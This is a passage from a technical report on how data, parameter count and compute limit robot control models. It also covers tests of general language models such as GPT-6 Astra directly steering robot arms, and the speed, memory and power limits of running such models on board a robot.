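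Wu and colleagues trained versions of LingBot-VLA on between 3,000 and 20,000 hours of data and tested them on 25 tasks with three kinds of real robot. Success rates rose throughout that range, with no sign of levelling off at 20,000 hours. In Generalist's law for GEN-0, error likewise falls steadily as the amount of data grows.

On the full test of 100 tasks, however, the best version of LingBot-VLA succeeded only 17% of the time, even after training on 130 demonstrations of each task. Under the same conditions, π0.5 succeeded 13% of the time and GR00T N1.6, the predecessor of Nvidia's current humanoid model, 7%. The tasks, which some of LingBot-VLA's developers had helped to design, were deliberately varied, and about half of the basic actions in them were not among the 100 most common in LingBot-VLA's training data. Companies report success rates of 90% or more on tasks they chose themselves.

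### Ways around the shortage

Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to build robots that are useful now and letting them collect data as they work. A hundred thousand robots running around the clock would record 100,000 years of experience in one year. Driving shows that this can work on a smaller scale, since Waymo had a reason to pay safety drivers for hundreds of thousands of hours because a paid service would follow. The method is harder to start in homes, where a robot has to be fairly capable before anyone will want one.

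Recordings of people are much cheaper than recordings of robots because they need no robot or remote operator. GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each new task, which suggests that human recordings can replace most robot data. But video doesn't show how hard a hand squeezes, and a robot's gripper can't copy every movement of human fingers. Generalist avoids part of this problem by having people wear sensors. The company has not published a comparison of how much an hour of each kind of recording improves performance, so outsiders can't tell how much robot data human recordings can replace.

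Simulation can produce training data without a person steering the robot. Sartor and Thompson point out that human steering produces at most 24 hours of data per robot per day, while simulated data grow with the available compute. Swift, the racing drone, learned almost entirely in simulation. But skills learned in simulation often fail in reality, and contact between objects is harder to simulate than flight. High scores in simulation don't guarantee real ability. LingBot-VLA succeeded 87 to 89% of the time on simulated tasks and 17% on real ones, though the tasks and the amounts of training data also differed, so the move from simulation to reality may not explain the whole gap.

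Developers can also pool data from robots with different bodies, as Google did when it taught RT-2-X skills from demonstrations recorded on other robot arms. RoboJEPA extends the approach to 12 kinds of robot, including humanoids. It also describes the same recorded movement in several ways, such as the gripper's path and the joints' speeds, which improved the model for the same amount of compute.

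Pooling data from different robots has limits too. In tests by Wu and colleagues, GR00T N1.6 did about as well as π0.5 on one kind of robot and much worse on the other three. They attribute the similar performance on that one robot to the large amount of data from it in GR00T's earlier training. Data from the same robot, or a very similar one, still seem to be more useful than data from others. Varied data also require a network large enough to learn from them, which RT-1 was not. This is the main reason that solving the data problem could raise the number of parameters robots need.

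### Which input is scarce now

For robots that handle objects, the evidence suggests that data limits performance more than parameters or compute do. RoboJEPA's developers increased parameters and compute without adding data, and performance nearly stopped improving. Wu and colleagues gave LingBot-VLA more data without changing its design, and performance kept improving. RoboJEPA neared its limit with less data than LingBot-VLA had, but the general formula predicts both results when the penalty for limited data is larger than the penalty for limited size.

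Compute is less likely to be the obstacle. RoboJEPA's largest run used about 1/230 of GPT-4's reported training compute, and π0 used about 1/350 by Epoch AI's estimate. Companies such as Google, Meta and Nvidia could afford far larger runs, but they have little reason to pay for them while the extra compute would mostly go into training on the same recordings again. Nvidia's adapted Cosmos model used about 1/15 of GPT-4's compute, also by Epoch AI's estimate, which suggests that robot models can use much more compute when they also learn from general video.

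Some models have too few parameters for the amount of data they are trained on, such as the smallest version of GEN-0, whose dataset was 13 times the size of LingBot-VLA's. A larger model can also help when data is scarce. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the largest backbone partly made up for missing demonstrations.

If data stop being the limit, robot models will probably grow. We can roughly estimate how much from the exponents of 0.32 to 0.66 found by Pearce and colleagues, if we assume that today's robot models are about the right size for their training budgets and that developers could make good use of GPT-4's reported training compute. Starting from π0's 3 billion parameters, the estimate is 20 to 140 billion. Starting from RoboJEPA's 8 billion, it is 45 to 290 billion.

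This calculation extrapolates exponents from a video game over a factor of several hundred, and nobody has shown that π0 or RoboJEPA is the best size for its compute budget. It also does not cover whether such a robot would be reliable enough for open-ended work. Still, the whole range is well below GPT-4's reported total of 1.8 trillion parameters, and only its upper end reaches GPT-4's 280 billion active parameters.

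## Language models that control robots directly

In most of the robots described so far, a network trained on robot data produced the movements, even when a language model chose the next step. Recent experiments leave that network out. A general language model receives camera images and outputs the next position for each gripper, and ordinary software moves the arm there. If this works well, the training that produces language ability may also produce physical skill, and the relevant parameter count would be the language model's.

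Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, set two rules for such a test. No network trained for movement may operate between the language model and the robot, and nobody may adjust the model's parameters for the test. In September 2026 they applied these rules to RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Each turn works as follows:

1. The model receives images from three cameras, the positions of the grippers and joints, and a text record of the attempt so far.
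2. It names a target position, angle or opening for one or both grippers, or gives up.
3. Software checks the target, plans a path to it and moves the arms.
4. The software reports how far each gripper ended up from its target, and the next turn begins.

The model gets at most 100 turns per attempt. It receives a written description of the task and of how RoboDojo awards points, but no distance measurements or object positions, so it has to estimate both from the images.

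### The RoboDojo ranking

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model in September 2026, succeeded in 472 of 2,100 trials on the RoboDojo benchmark. Its success rate averaged 22.48% over the five groups of tasks, higher than any of the 40 public policies (trained robot-control networks) on the leaderboard. The best of those, DM0.5, averaged 19.34%. Of the two other language models that used the same interface, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.88%, and DeepSeek-Flash averaged 1.92% in a shorter test of 420 trials.

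The table gives success rates for ten of the 43 entries. The ranks come from a score that includes partial credit, so a higher rank doesn't always mean a higher success rate.

| Rank | Model | Parameters | Average | Precision tasks | Open tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6 Astra | not disclosed | 22.48% | 4.00% | 31.00% |
| 2 | DM0.5 | not established | 19.34% | 16.75% | 2.08% |
| 3 | GalaxeaVLA (G0.5) | not established | 14.88% | 20.42% | 1.58% |
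| 4 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | not established | 13.93% | 18.83% | 3.58% |
| 9 | π0.5 | about 3 billion | 6.91% | 5.50% | 1.67% |
| 27 | π0 | about 3 billion | 1.53% | 0.75% | 0.25% |
| 28 | DeepSeek-Flash | 552 billion, if it is V4.1 | 1.92% | 0.00% | 6.25% |
| 29 | GR00T N1.7 | 3 billion | 1.31% | 0.67% | 0.17% |
| 33 | GPT-5.5 | about 4.7 trillion, by Li's estimate | 0.88% | 0.00% | 2.75% |
| 43 | OpenVLA-OFT | about 7 billion | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.08% |

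Astra leads on average only because of the Open group. According to *RoboDojo* (2026), the eight tasks in this group give the robot unfamiliar instructions that call for skills found elsewhere in the training data. Astra succeeded in 31% of trials of these tasks, and no public policy reached 5%. The average gives all five groups equal weight, and without the Open group, DM0.5 would lead with 23.7% to Astra's 20.4%. However, a robot doing open-ended work would normally get unfamiliar instructions.

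Precision tasks, such as inserting tubes into a rack, gave the opposite result. Astra succeeded in 4.00% of them and GalaxeaVLA in 20.42%. Astra could fail even when it identified the right action. In at least one trial of a mahjong task, it identified the correct tile to match its opponent's play, but it completed none of its 50 attempts, while GalaxeaVLA succeeded 90% of the time. On a task that involves solving an equation, Astra succeeded in 40% of trials and no public policy succeeded in any.

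The comparison somewhat favours the language models, because the public policies did not get the written task descriptions. Outsiders also cannot check whether OpenAI's training data included material about the benchmark or recordings of robots.

### What the ranking says about size

A very large model can fail almost completely at physical tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 16 of its 2,100 trials, and ten of those were in one task, picking up a named object. By Li's estimate, GPT-5.5 has over 1,500 times as many parameters as π0.5, which succeeded nearly eight times as often. Even the bottom of Li's range, 1.5 trillion parameters, would make it 500 times as large as π0.5.

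Zhang and colleagues do not specify which version of DeepSeek-Flash they used. If it was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, then the same model that could not work out usable gripper positions by itself was the best backbone in the ScaleVLA experiments. Its internal features would then contain enough information to guide a trained action head, and a small amount of training on movement would matter more than hundreds of billions of parameters without it.

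The trained policies don't rank by size either, as far as their sizes are known. The ranking doesn't list parameter counts, and π0.5 is the only policy in the top ten whose size is confirmed. The other sizes still need to be checked against the developers' documentation. Further down the ranking, π0 and GR00T N1.7 are about as large as π0.5 but succeeded about a fifth as often. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA, came last.

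Astra's result does not show how many parameters physical skill requires, because OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size. Astra succeeded about 25 times as often as GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI may have made Astra larger, but it may also have changed the training data, the training method or the way the model processes images. Isolating the effect of size would require comparing several sizes of one language model through the same interface, and none of the studies of Astra does this.

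### How much of the weakness came from the interface

*JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the software around Astra contributed to its poor precision. The researchers kept Astra's parameters fixed and tested one software design at a time on 111 trials that covered all 42 tasks, repeating the tasks whose results varied most from trial to trial.

Their first change kept every image from the attempt. The original interface kept images only from the last two turns, so the model had no image of anything that an arm had since covered. Their second change stopped each motion after 20 control steps, or about 0.8 seconds. The path planner occasionally produced a wild swing across the table, and previously the whole motion ran before Astra received another image.

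They then added readings from the grippers and a depth image, which gives the distance to each point in the scene. Finally, they let Astra run code to calculate positions from the images and removed the limit of 100 turns. The table shows scores out of 100, with partial credit.

| Interface | Overall score | Precision score | Success rate | Minimum cost per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.7 | 12.7 | 22.5% | not given |
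| All images kept | 34.7 | 9.4 | 27.1% | $3.76 |
| Motions stop after 20 steps | 38.0 | 25.0 | 31.0% | $4.94 |
| Gripper readings added | 39.8 | 19.7 | 33.3% | $5.51 |
| Depth images added | 42.4 | 20.6 | 35.4% | $7.74 |
| Code for coordinates, no turn limit | 50.3 | 29.1 | 43.3% | $12.53 |

Astra's precision score more than doubled, to about the level of the best trained policies (on the full benchmark, GalaxeaVLA scored 28.3 on precision tasks and DM0.5 scored 24.8). Much of the weakness found in the first evaluation therefore came from the interface. The exact gain is uncertain because the precision score also fell twice during the revisions, and because all the figures for the original interface except its overall score come from the full 2,100 trials, not the 111 reported for the new designs. Wang and colleagues also used those 111 trials to choose their designs, which tends to make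 the final version look better than it would on new trials.

The depth images came from Depth Pro, a separate trained network that estimates distance from an ordinary photograph. Its estimates were off by tens of centimetres, but in a set of 42 trials, Astra closed its gripper on nothing 16 times with depth images and 41 times without them. More reasoning did not help as much. With the 20-step limit on motions but no gripper readings or depth images, Astra scored 33.3 with low reasoning effort, 38.0 with medium and 37.4 with high.

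These results make a failed test weaker evidence that a model has too few parameters. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash might also do better with the improved interface. However, a bad interface cannot fully explain their failure, because Astra succeeded far more often with the same one.

### More attempts and more preparation

The highest result on RoboDojo, a success rate of 81.9%, came from giving Astra much more practice material and time (Joint Research Team, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, 2026). Before the tests, Astra studied the benchmark's training demonstrations and wrote notes, sample movements and small programs for each task. It could consult these during every trial and had up to ten times the usual number of movement steps.

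The extra steps accounted for much of the result. With the package but the usual step limit, Astra succeeded only about a third as often. The extra steps let it detect a failed grasp and try again, and precision tasks gained the most. Retrying is easy in simulation, but the Joint Research Team found that on real robots, safety, mechanical limits and the need to act in time prevented Astra from using extra attempts to succeed more often.

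Demonstrations can raise or lower Astra's success rate, depending on how it is able to use them. Zhang and colleagues gave Astra a single demonstration of the same task with the objects in different places. Success fell from 22.9% to 17.9% with a demonstration made up of images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% with a written description. Astra may have copied positions that were wrong for the new scene, but the experiment could not establish this. With the Joint Research Team's larger packages, success on four humanoid tasks rose from 70.8% to 90.8% at the usual step limit.

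A trained policy stores what it learned from demonstrations in its parameters, but Astra stored part of it in the packages as text and code, which a parameter count leaves out. The packages also helped less as the test tasks became less like the demonstrated ones. A score of 81.9% under these conditions therefore suggests competence at many rehearsed tasks more than an ability to do open-ended work.

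### Pairing Astra with a small policy

In another approach, a small trained policy proposes movements and a language model can correct them. The Galbot Team (2026) paired Astra with π0.5 in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*. On RoboDojo, π0.5 proposed 50 steps at a time. Astra either let the robot carry out the first 1 to 15 steps or replaced them with its own correction of 1 to 5 steps.

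| Test | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Astra with π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab, ten tasks with one arm | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| RoboDojo, ten tasks | 16% | 26% | 48% |
| RoboCasa, short tasks from π0.5's training | 52% | 28% | 52% |
| RoboCasa, long tasks from π0.5's training | 12% | 16% | 28% |
| RoboCasa, long tasks outside π0.5's training | 4% | 56% | 36% |

On RoboDojo, the pair did almost twice as well as Astra alone. π0.5 supplied 85.6% of the steps, though it has less than 1% of the pair's parameters if Astra's total is anywhere in the range for frontier models. Astra's occasional corrections tripled the success rate π0.5 achieves alone.

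The pairing helped most where the small policy had already been trained on the task. On RoboDojo, the team used a version of π0.5 trained on the benchmark's own tasks. On RoboLab, π0.5 had no training on the test tasks, and its suggestions slightly reduced Astra's success rate. The reduction was much larger on the unfamiliar tasks in RoboCasa. Across all 75 RoboCasa trials, however, the pair succeeded 29 times and Astra alone 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

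The 98% on RoboLab warrants some caution, since the ten tasks mostly involve picking things up and putting them down with one arm. The Joint Research Team also tested Astra on RoboLab and describes its success there as moderate. NVIDIA reports that robot policies rank in much the same order on RoboLab as on RoboArena, a benchmark with real robots, but their success rates on the two may still differ.

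Results from pairing language models with VLAs have improved quickly. In July 2026, Berman and colleagues at Anthropic found that language models supervising a VLA generally did worse than the VLA working alone. With older models as supervisors, the VLA lost most of its ability. The best newer models preserved most of it, partly because they were better at recognising when a proposed movement would fail, and they sometimes helped with tasks that the VLA could not do alone. Two months later, Astra improved on π0.5 in most of the Galbot Team's tests. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress.

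### Fingers and legs

The case for trained controllers is strongest when many joints have to move together. In ten tasks with simulated human-like hands, Astra scored 16.6 out of 100 alone, π0.5 scored 44.2 alone, and the two scored 61.6 together. When they worked together, Astra supplied only 12% of the steps, and its most common corrections were for missed grasps, dropped objects and failed placements.

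The Galbot Team also asked Astra to keep turning a cylinder within one hand at a set speed. A policy trained only for this task kept the cylinder within the permitted error 76.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Astra. Astra usually held on to the cylinder but barely turned it. Turning an object requires some fingers to let go and move while others support it, but Astra tended to keep its grip unchanged.

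Walking was harder still. Astra had to describe the motion of a humanoid's whole body for a trained controller to follow, using 1,625 numbers for each half-second piece. It made five attempts at one obstacle course and never reached the goal. On the first, the robot fell after about 1.6 metres, and on the next three it stayed upright but made almost no progress. For the fifth, Astra also received a sample of walking, and the robot was 6.5 metres from the goal when the attempt ended after 30 seconds. PASSAGE, a system that generates the motion with a trained network, finished the same course in 13 seconds.

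Those 30 seconds of walking took 250 calls to Astra, at an average of 39.86 seconds each. The simulator paused during each call, for a total of nearly three hours, whereas a real humanoid would have fallen long before the first response arrived.

Astra did much better when a trained controller coordinated the body. In six humanoid tasks, including picking things up and handing them over, Astra chose the actions and the controller produced the whole-body motion. Together they succeeded in 50 of 60 trials. Astra could also revise its written instructions after each attempt. The result shows that Astra can competently direct a walking body despite being unable to generate a walk itself.

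### Results on real robots

Tests on real robots have gone worse than those in simulation. Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests after Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment. One of the 33 trials they kept succeeded fully. The sample is too small and selective to estimate a success rate, but the damage is enough to show that the system isn't safe to leave unattended.

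*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports 40% success on real robots without demonstrations. Astra was reliable at basic picking and placing, but failed completely at some tasks with tight physical constraints. It sometimes chose unsafe grips or movements the arm could not make.

They also built a simulated test whose tasks are easy to understand but hard to carry out. The robot must line objects up exactly, or move and rotate them at the same time. Astra succeeded in 11.1% of these trials, compared with 76.0% on RoboTwin 2.0, an established benchmark for two-armed robots. Weak language skills or general knowledge probably don't explain the low score, since the tasks require little of either.

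### Does general scale produce physical skill?

These results may mean that physical skill comes with general scale, as skill in arithmetic and programming did. Anthropic attributes its own models' progress in operating a robot dog to general scaling, with no special effort in robotics. The pace of change also supports the idea. When Berman and colleagues let language models control a simulated arm directly on LIBERO in July 2026, the models completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks. By October, Astra was completing nearly all the tasks in several harder versions of LIBERO, according to the Joint Research Team.

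That comparison exaggerates the speed of progress because Astra, unlike the earlier models, was given demonstrations of the tasks. The RoboDojo comparison between GPT-5.5 and Astra is better evidence because both used the same interface. It shows that general models can gain a great deal of physical skill in one generation. But "general scale" includes data and training compute as well as parameters, and if Li's estimate is right, GPT-5.5's near-total failure shows that trillions of parameters are not enough.

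The other reading is that general models supply judgement while small trained policies supply movement. The results with hands and humanoids fit this well. Precision tasks fit it less well since *JustRUA*, in which Astra matched trained policies without using one. Astra also outperformed the combination of a general model and a small policy on unfamiliar RoboCasa tasks, which shows that a small policy can reduce performance. On present evidence, a general model can handle slow work with grippers by itself, but needs a trained controller when it must balance or move fingers continuously.

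A large model can also produce a small controller instead of operating one. Zhang and colleagues asked Astra to write a program that plays a simulated piano with two robot hands. After 33 attempts, including the final test, its program scored 0.902 out of 1 on a simple tune, compared with 0.886 for movements learned by reinforcement learning. The program contained no neural network, so the robot would need no parameters to play the tune. The score fell to 0.683 when the researchers moved the tune up two semitones. On new music, the unchanged program scored 0.903 for a C major scale but only 0.556 for a D major scale, so it would need revising for some pieces.

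The judgement may not have to come from a model of Astra's size. In *VICTR*, Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) helped π0.5 with a much smaller network, which compares the current camera images with a recorded demonstration and estimates how much of the task the robot has completed. The software then gives π0.5 the matching moment from a set of ten demonstrations. The researchers had trained π0.5 further to use such examples. The part of the added network that makes the estimate has 270 million parameters, not counting a separate vision encoder.

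On eight unfamiliar tasks with a real robot, success rose from 6.2% to 23.8%. The paper also gives a second pair of figures, 2.7% and 25.0%. A success rate of around 25% is still far too low for unattended work, and the robot needed demonstrations of every new task. But the system has only a few billion parameters, so at least some of the judgement π0.5 lacks does not require a frontier language model.

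## Limits set by speed, memory and power

A simulator can pause while a model computes, as it did during Astra's calls of 39.86 seconds each, but a real robot keeps moving or falling, so its model has to answer in time. A model that runs on board also has to fit in the robot's memory and run on its battery. A frontier language model meets none of these three requirements on current hardware, but a robot can still use one for work that isn't urgent.

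### How fast each job has to be

Balance is the most urgent task. If a standing humanoid's centre of mass is a metre above the ground, a small lean grows about 2.7-fold every √(1/9.8) ≈ 0.32 seconds. During a delay of 40 milliseconds the lean grows by about 13%, which the legs can correct, but a delay of one second multiplies it more than twentyfold. Learned walking controllers typically choose new joint targets about 50 times a second, and the motor electronics adjust the force about 1,000 times a second.

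Grasping tolerates slower responses. The simulated arm in LIBERO carries out 20 actions a second, and other setups use 30 to 50. A delay of a few hundred milliseconds does little harm if the object is stationary. The robot with the 552-billion-parameter backbone plugged in its charger even though the model took 216 milliseconds to produce each action chunk. But an object on a conveyor belt moving at half a metre a second travels 10 centimetres in 200 milliseconds.

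A robot can usually take a second or more to plan, because the exact moment it decides to clear the plates before wiping the table rarely matters. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) reports that robots that pair a slow vision-language model with a fast controller run the slow model perhaps 5 to 10 times a second. For a whole VLA, the paper treats 10 runs a second as acceptable and 100 as high performance.

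### What fits on board

Nvidia's Jetson Thor is a current computer for humanoids and other robots. Its larger version has 128 gigabytes of memory, reads from it at 273 gigabytes per second and draws 40 to 130 watts (Maheshwari, 2025, *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI*). The memory holds at most 128 billion parameters at 8 bits (one byte) each, or 256 billion at 4 bits each. The practical limit is lower because camera images, other software and intermediate results also need space.

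As on a server, the time to read the parameters sets a minimum delay for a dense model:

| Parameters | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Time to read once at 8 bits | Time to read once at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 3 GB | 1.5 GB | 11 ms | 5.5 ms |
| 7 billion | 7 GB | 3.5 GB | 26 ms | 13 ms |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | 3.7 s | 1.8 s |

The last row is hypothetical, since a trillion parameters need about four times Thor's memory even at 4 bits each. GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion would need seven times Thor's memory.

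Faster processors do little to shorten these times. Nvidia's *back to school* lists a reading speed of 204.8 gigabytes per second for the older Jetson AGX Orin, so Thor reads parameters only a third faster, although Nvidia advertises up to 7.5 times the computing power. *Characterizing VLA Models* (2026) found that robot models that reason in text ran only 1.4 times as fast on Thor as on Orin. Nvidia also sells a Thor computer with 32 gigabytes of memory and the same reading speed as the larger version. Nvidia says the two run models about equally fast and recommends the smaller one to cut costs while memory is expensive. The smaller computer could hold at most 64 billion parameters at 4 bits each.

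Bigger chips would drain a robot's battery too quickly. A 2-kilowatt-hour battery that powered nothing else could run Thor at 130 watts for about 15 hours. The 552-billion-parameter backbone ran on four H200 chips, which together can draw about 2.8 kilowatts and would empty the same battery in 43 minutes.

A single desktop graphics card is a less extreme alternative. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) calculated that its model needs at least 108 milliseconds per run on a 575-watt card and at least 340 milliseconds on Thor. The measured delay on the card was 225 milliseconds, about twice the calculated minimum, so the delay on Thor would probably also be well above its minimum.

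A mixture of experts eases the limit on time. If a model has 1 trillion parameters at 4 bits each but uses only 50 billion of them for each token, Thor's memory speed would allow one token every 92 milliseconds, compared with one every 1.8 seconds if it used them all. But the model would still take up 500 gigabytes of memory.

Maheshwari reports a smaller example that does fit. Thor generated 226 tokens per second with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, and 79 with the dense Qwen3-32B. The mixture of experts was only 2.9 times as fast, although it uses about a tenth as many parameters per token. One likely reason is that the test handled up to eight requests at once, and different requests need different experts. A robot can have the same problem with a single request. π0 processes 768 image tokens together, and a mixture of experts could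 need nearly all its experts to process that many.

### Measured delays on a robot's computer

Real delays are longer than the time needed to read the parameters. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, an H100 chip in a data centre needs at least 3.7 milliseconds per token to read them. *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (2026) measured a total delay of 9.6 milliseconds per token, or 5.7 with better-optimised software.

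*VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 VLAs with 0.45 to 8 billion parameters on Thor. The fastest took 77 milliseconds per run and the slowest 6.3 seconds, but parameter count explained only 9% of the variation. The number of steps a model has to carry out one after another mattered more. The slowest, VLA-0, writes its movements as text, so it needs 208 tokens at about 30 milliseconds each. GR00T N1.7 is almost as large, but it refines a whole chunk of movements together in a few steps and takes 119 milliseconds.

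Among models that produce movements in the same way, larger ones still take longer. OpenVLA-OFT has 5.2 times as many parameters as VLA-Adapter and takes 2.7 times as long. All 18 models are far smaller than frontier language models, whose parameters alone would take too long to read from memory.

Better software can greatly reduce a model's delay. Xu and colleagues cut π0.5's delay from 318 to 44 milliseconds with faster code and parameters stored at 4 or 8 bits. By their figures, reading the parameters takes at least 17 of those 44 milliseconds. They checked that the movements stayed similar, but didn't test whether the robot still succeeded as often.

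The speeds of larger models have only been calculated. Jiang and colleagues scaled up π0's design and estimated how often Thor could run each version at 16 bits per parameter. They calculated 19 runs a second for the original, which has 2.7 billion parameters by their count, 3.9 for a version with 9.1 billion, and 2.1 for one with 16.7 billion. When they checked their method against a real system, the system reached 73 to 83% of the calculated speed. *Characterizing VLA Models* simulated models of up to 100 billion parameters on robot computers with faster memory than today's, and the models still fell well short of 10 runs a second.

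### Moving while the model computes

An action chunk spreads the delay of one run over many movements. With its standard software, π0.5 takes 405 milliseconds per run on Thor but produces 50 actions, an average of one every 8 milliseconds, while LIBERO needs one every 50 milliseconds. By this measure, 10 of the 19 setups that Xu and colleagues tested were fast enough. Jiang and colleagues calculated that going from 50 to 250 actions would lengthen a run by only 11% on a data-centre chip. But the robot carries out the whole chunk without looking again, and 50 actions last 2.5 seconds at LIBERO's speed.

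A robot that waits for each new chunk also stops between chunks, a problem that *FutureRTC* (2026) describes as stalling. The solution is to compute the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) does this in three steps:

1. The software predicts the next delay from recent ones.
2. It starts computing a new chunk from the latest images, while the robot continues with the old one. It steers the new chunk to agree with the old one where they overlap.
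3. When the new chunk is ready, the robot skips the actions whose time has already passed and continues from there.

In *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026), for example, each chunk has 60 actions and lasts two seconds. One run of the model takes about 170 milliseconds, so the first six actions of a new chunk arrive too late to use. The main experiments set the delay at eight actions, or 267 milliseconds.

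The new chunk may not fit smoothly onto the old one, because the robot has moved since the camera took the images. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) found that both jumps between chunks and inconsistencies within them reduce performance. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) trains the model to continue from the actions the robot will carry out while the model computes the new chunk.

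Overlapping the chunks removes the pauses but does not make the robot react faster. Suppose the robot uses one second of each chunk and the delay is 267 milliseconds. If a cup tips over just after the camera takes an image, the robot may not respond for almost 1.3 seconds. That delay may be acceptable for folding laundry, but not for walking.

### Sharing the work with a larger model

A robot could reason occasionally and act quickly in between. DeepThinkVLA, one of the models that Xu and colleagues timed, normally writes out its reasoning before it acts, which takes 2.4 seconds on Thor. Without the reasoning it takes 142 milliseconds. Xu and colleagues did not test how reasoning only occasionally would affect the robot's success rate.

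Two-part systems such as Helix, a humanoid model from Figure AI, use separate networks for language and movement. Jiang and colleagues estimated that if π0 worked this way on Thor, with its language part running only five times a second, the robot could update its movements 28 times a second instead of 19. The gain is modest because π0's language part is small and both parts share one chip. It would be much larger with a frontier model as the language part, but such a model would have to run elsewhere.

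A remote server removes the limits on memory and power and adds the delay of the network. Jiang and colleagues calculated the total delay for π0 on Thor and on a B100, a data-centre chip:

| Where π0 runs | Connection | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Thor, on the robot | none | 53 ms |
| B100, nearby | Wi-Fi 7 | 8 ms |
| B100, nearby | 5G | 28 ms |
| B100, nearby | 4G | 73 ms |
| B100, in a distant data centre | 4G | 273 ms |

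Running the model on a server is faster than running it on the robot unless the connection is poor. Splitting the model between them is usually worse than running all of it on either one. If the backbone runs on the server and the action head on the robot, the robot has to download the backbone's internal results for every run, which takes 44 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 over 5G.

These figures assume a steady connection, which a robot moving around a building may not have. If the connection drops, the robot can keep going for perhaps two seconds while it finishes its current chunk. A robot arm can then stop where it is. A walking robot would fall if its balance depended on the server, and a car in traffic has to keep steering until it can pull over. The controllers for balance and safe stopping therefore have to run on board. Some owners may also object to sending camera images from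 their homes to a remote server.

Distillation is another way to use a large model without running it on board. The large teacher model is used only to train a smaller student, so it doesn't have to run in real time. But Nvidia has not published the size or speed of its Alpamayo students, and the rover project lists distillation only as future work, so there is little public evidence of how much of a large teacher's physical skill a small student can retain.

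A smaller student is not always much faster. SmolVLA has about a ninth of π0.5's parameters, but with its standard software it takes 191 milliseconds on Thor, nearly half as long as π0.5. Developers can instead train a student the same size as its teacher to refine its movements in fewer steps. InternVLA-A1.5 takes 1.2 seconds on Thor, and each of its roughly ten steps takes 107 milliseconds. A one-step version with the same number of parameters would take about 0.28 seconds, though it would be useful only if it still produced good movements.

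### Repeating a computation instead of adding parameters

A network can also do more computation without storing more parameters by running the same layers several times. Eight passes through a block of 100 million parameters take as much computation as one pass through eight separate blocks of that size, which together store 800 million parameters.

Tur, Naghiyev and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent-Depth VLA*, built a robot model this way on a backbone with 0.5 billion parameters. Its action head starts from random numbers and passes them repeatedly through one shared block, which also receives the backbone's description of the scene each time. The success rate on LIBERO depended strongly on the number of passes:

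| Passes | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 8.4% | 40.5% | 84.1% | 92.6% | 93.0% | 93.1% | 92.1% |

The 8.4% score after one pass exaggerates the benefit of repeated passes, because the model trained with about 32 passes on average and had little training in producing a good answer after just one. A network designed for a single pass would score much higher. Repetition can replace only some of the missing parameters, since the scores stop rising after 8 to 12 passes and extra passes cannot add knowledge that the network never stored.

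Still, 93.0% is a high score for such a small model. The 7-billion-parameter models in the same comparison scored 75% to 87%, although Tur and colleagues left out OpenVLA-OFT, a stronger model of that size that they cite elsewhere. π0's published score of 94.2% is also slightly higher than the small model's. On a real two-armed robot, the version with eight passes made more progress than π0.5 on four household tasks, including folding a towel and toasting bread.

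The model can also vary the number of passes, stopping when another would barely change the planned movements. This usually happens sooner when the robot is moving through open space than when it is grasping something. This way, the model scored 92.5% with an average of 7.9 passes, about a third fewer than the 12 that gave 93.0%.

Repeating a shared block saves memory but not necessarily time, because the chip may have to read the block again on every pass. A mixture of experts, by contrast, saves time but not memory.

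A robot can also generate several possible movements and have a second model choose between them. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, trained a checking model with 1 billion parameters to score how well a movement matches an instruction. Before the robot starts, a vision-language model rewrites the instruction in eight ways. π0 then proposes five action chunks for each wording. The checker picks the wording whose chunks score best on average, and the robot carries out the best of those five.

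In simulated tests with instructions worded to confuse the robot, π0 alone succeeded 41.5% of the time in familiar settings and 29.7% in unfamiliar ones. Training π0 on reworded instructions raised these rates to 44% and about 49%, and adding the checker raised them to 65.5% and 62.0%. On two tasks with a real robot, the checker improved success by 30 and 60 percentage points. An earlier checker with 7 billion parameters did worse than the new one in the simulated tests, so how a checker is trained can matter more than its size.

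The checker corrects misunderstandings more than clumsy movements, and it can choose only from the actions the policy proposes. On a harder benchmark, it raised π0.5's success rate from 3.8% to 13.1%, which is still very low.

Generating candidates can take much longer than checking them. On a desktop graphics card, Kwok and colleagues measured 63 milliseconds for one candidate and 453 for sixteen, of which the checker took only 8. At that rate, the 40 candidates in their tests would take more than a second. Generating fewer candidates can add much less delay. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) found that generating five chunks instead of one on Nvidia's Orin added only 3.5% to the delay of π0.5 and 12.1% to that of GR00T N1.7. This may be because the five chunks share one instruction and one set of images, whereas each new wording of the instruction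 requires another run of the backbone.

### What has to run on the robot

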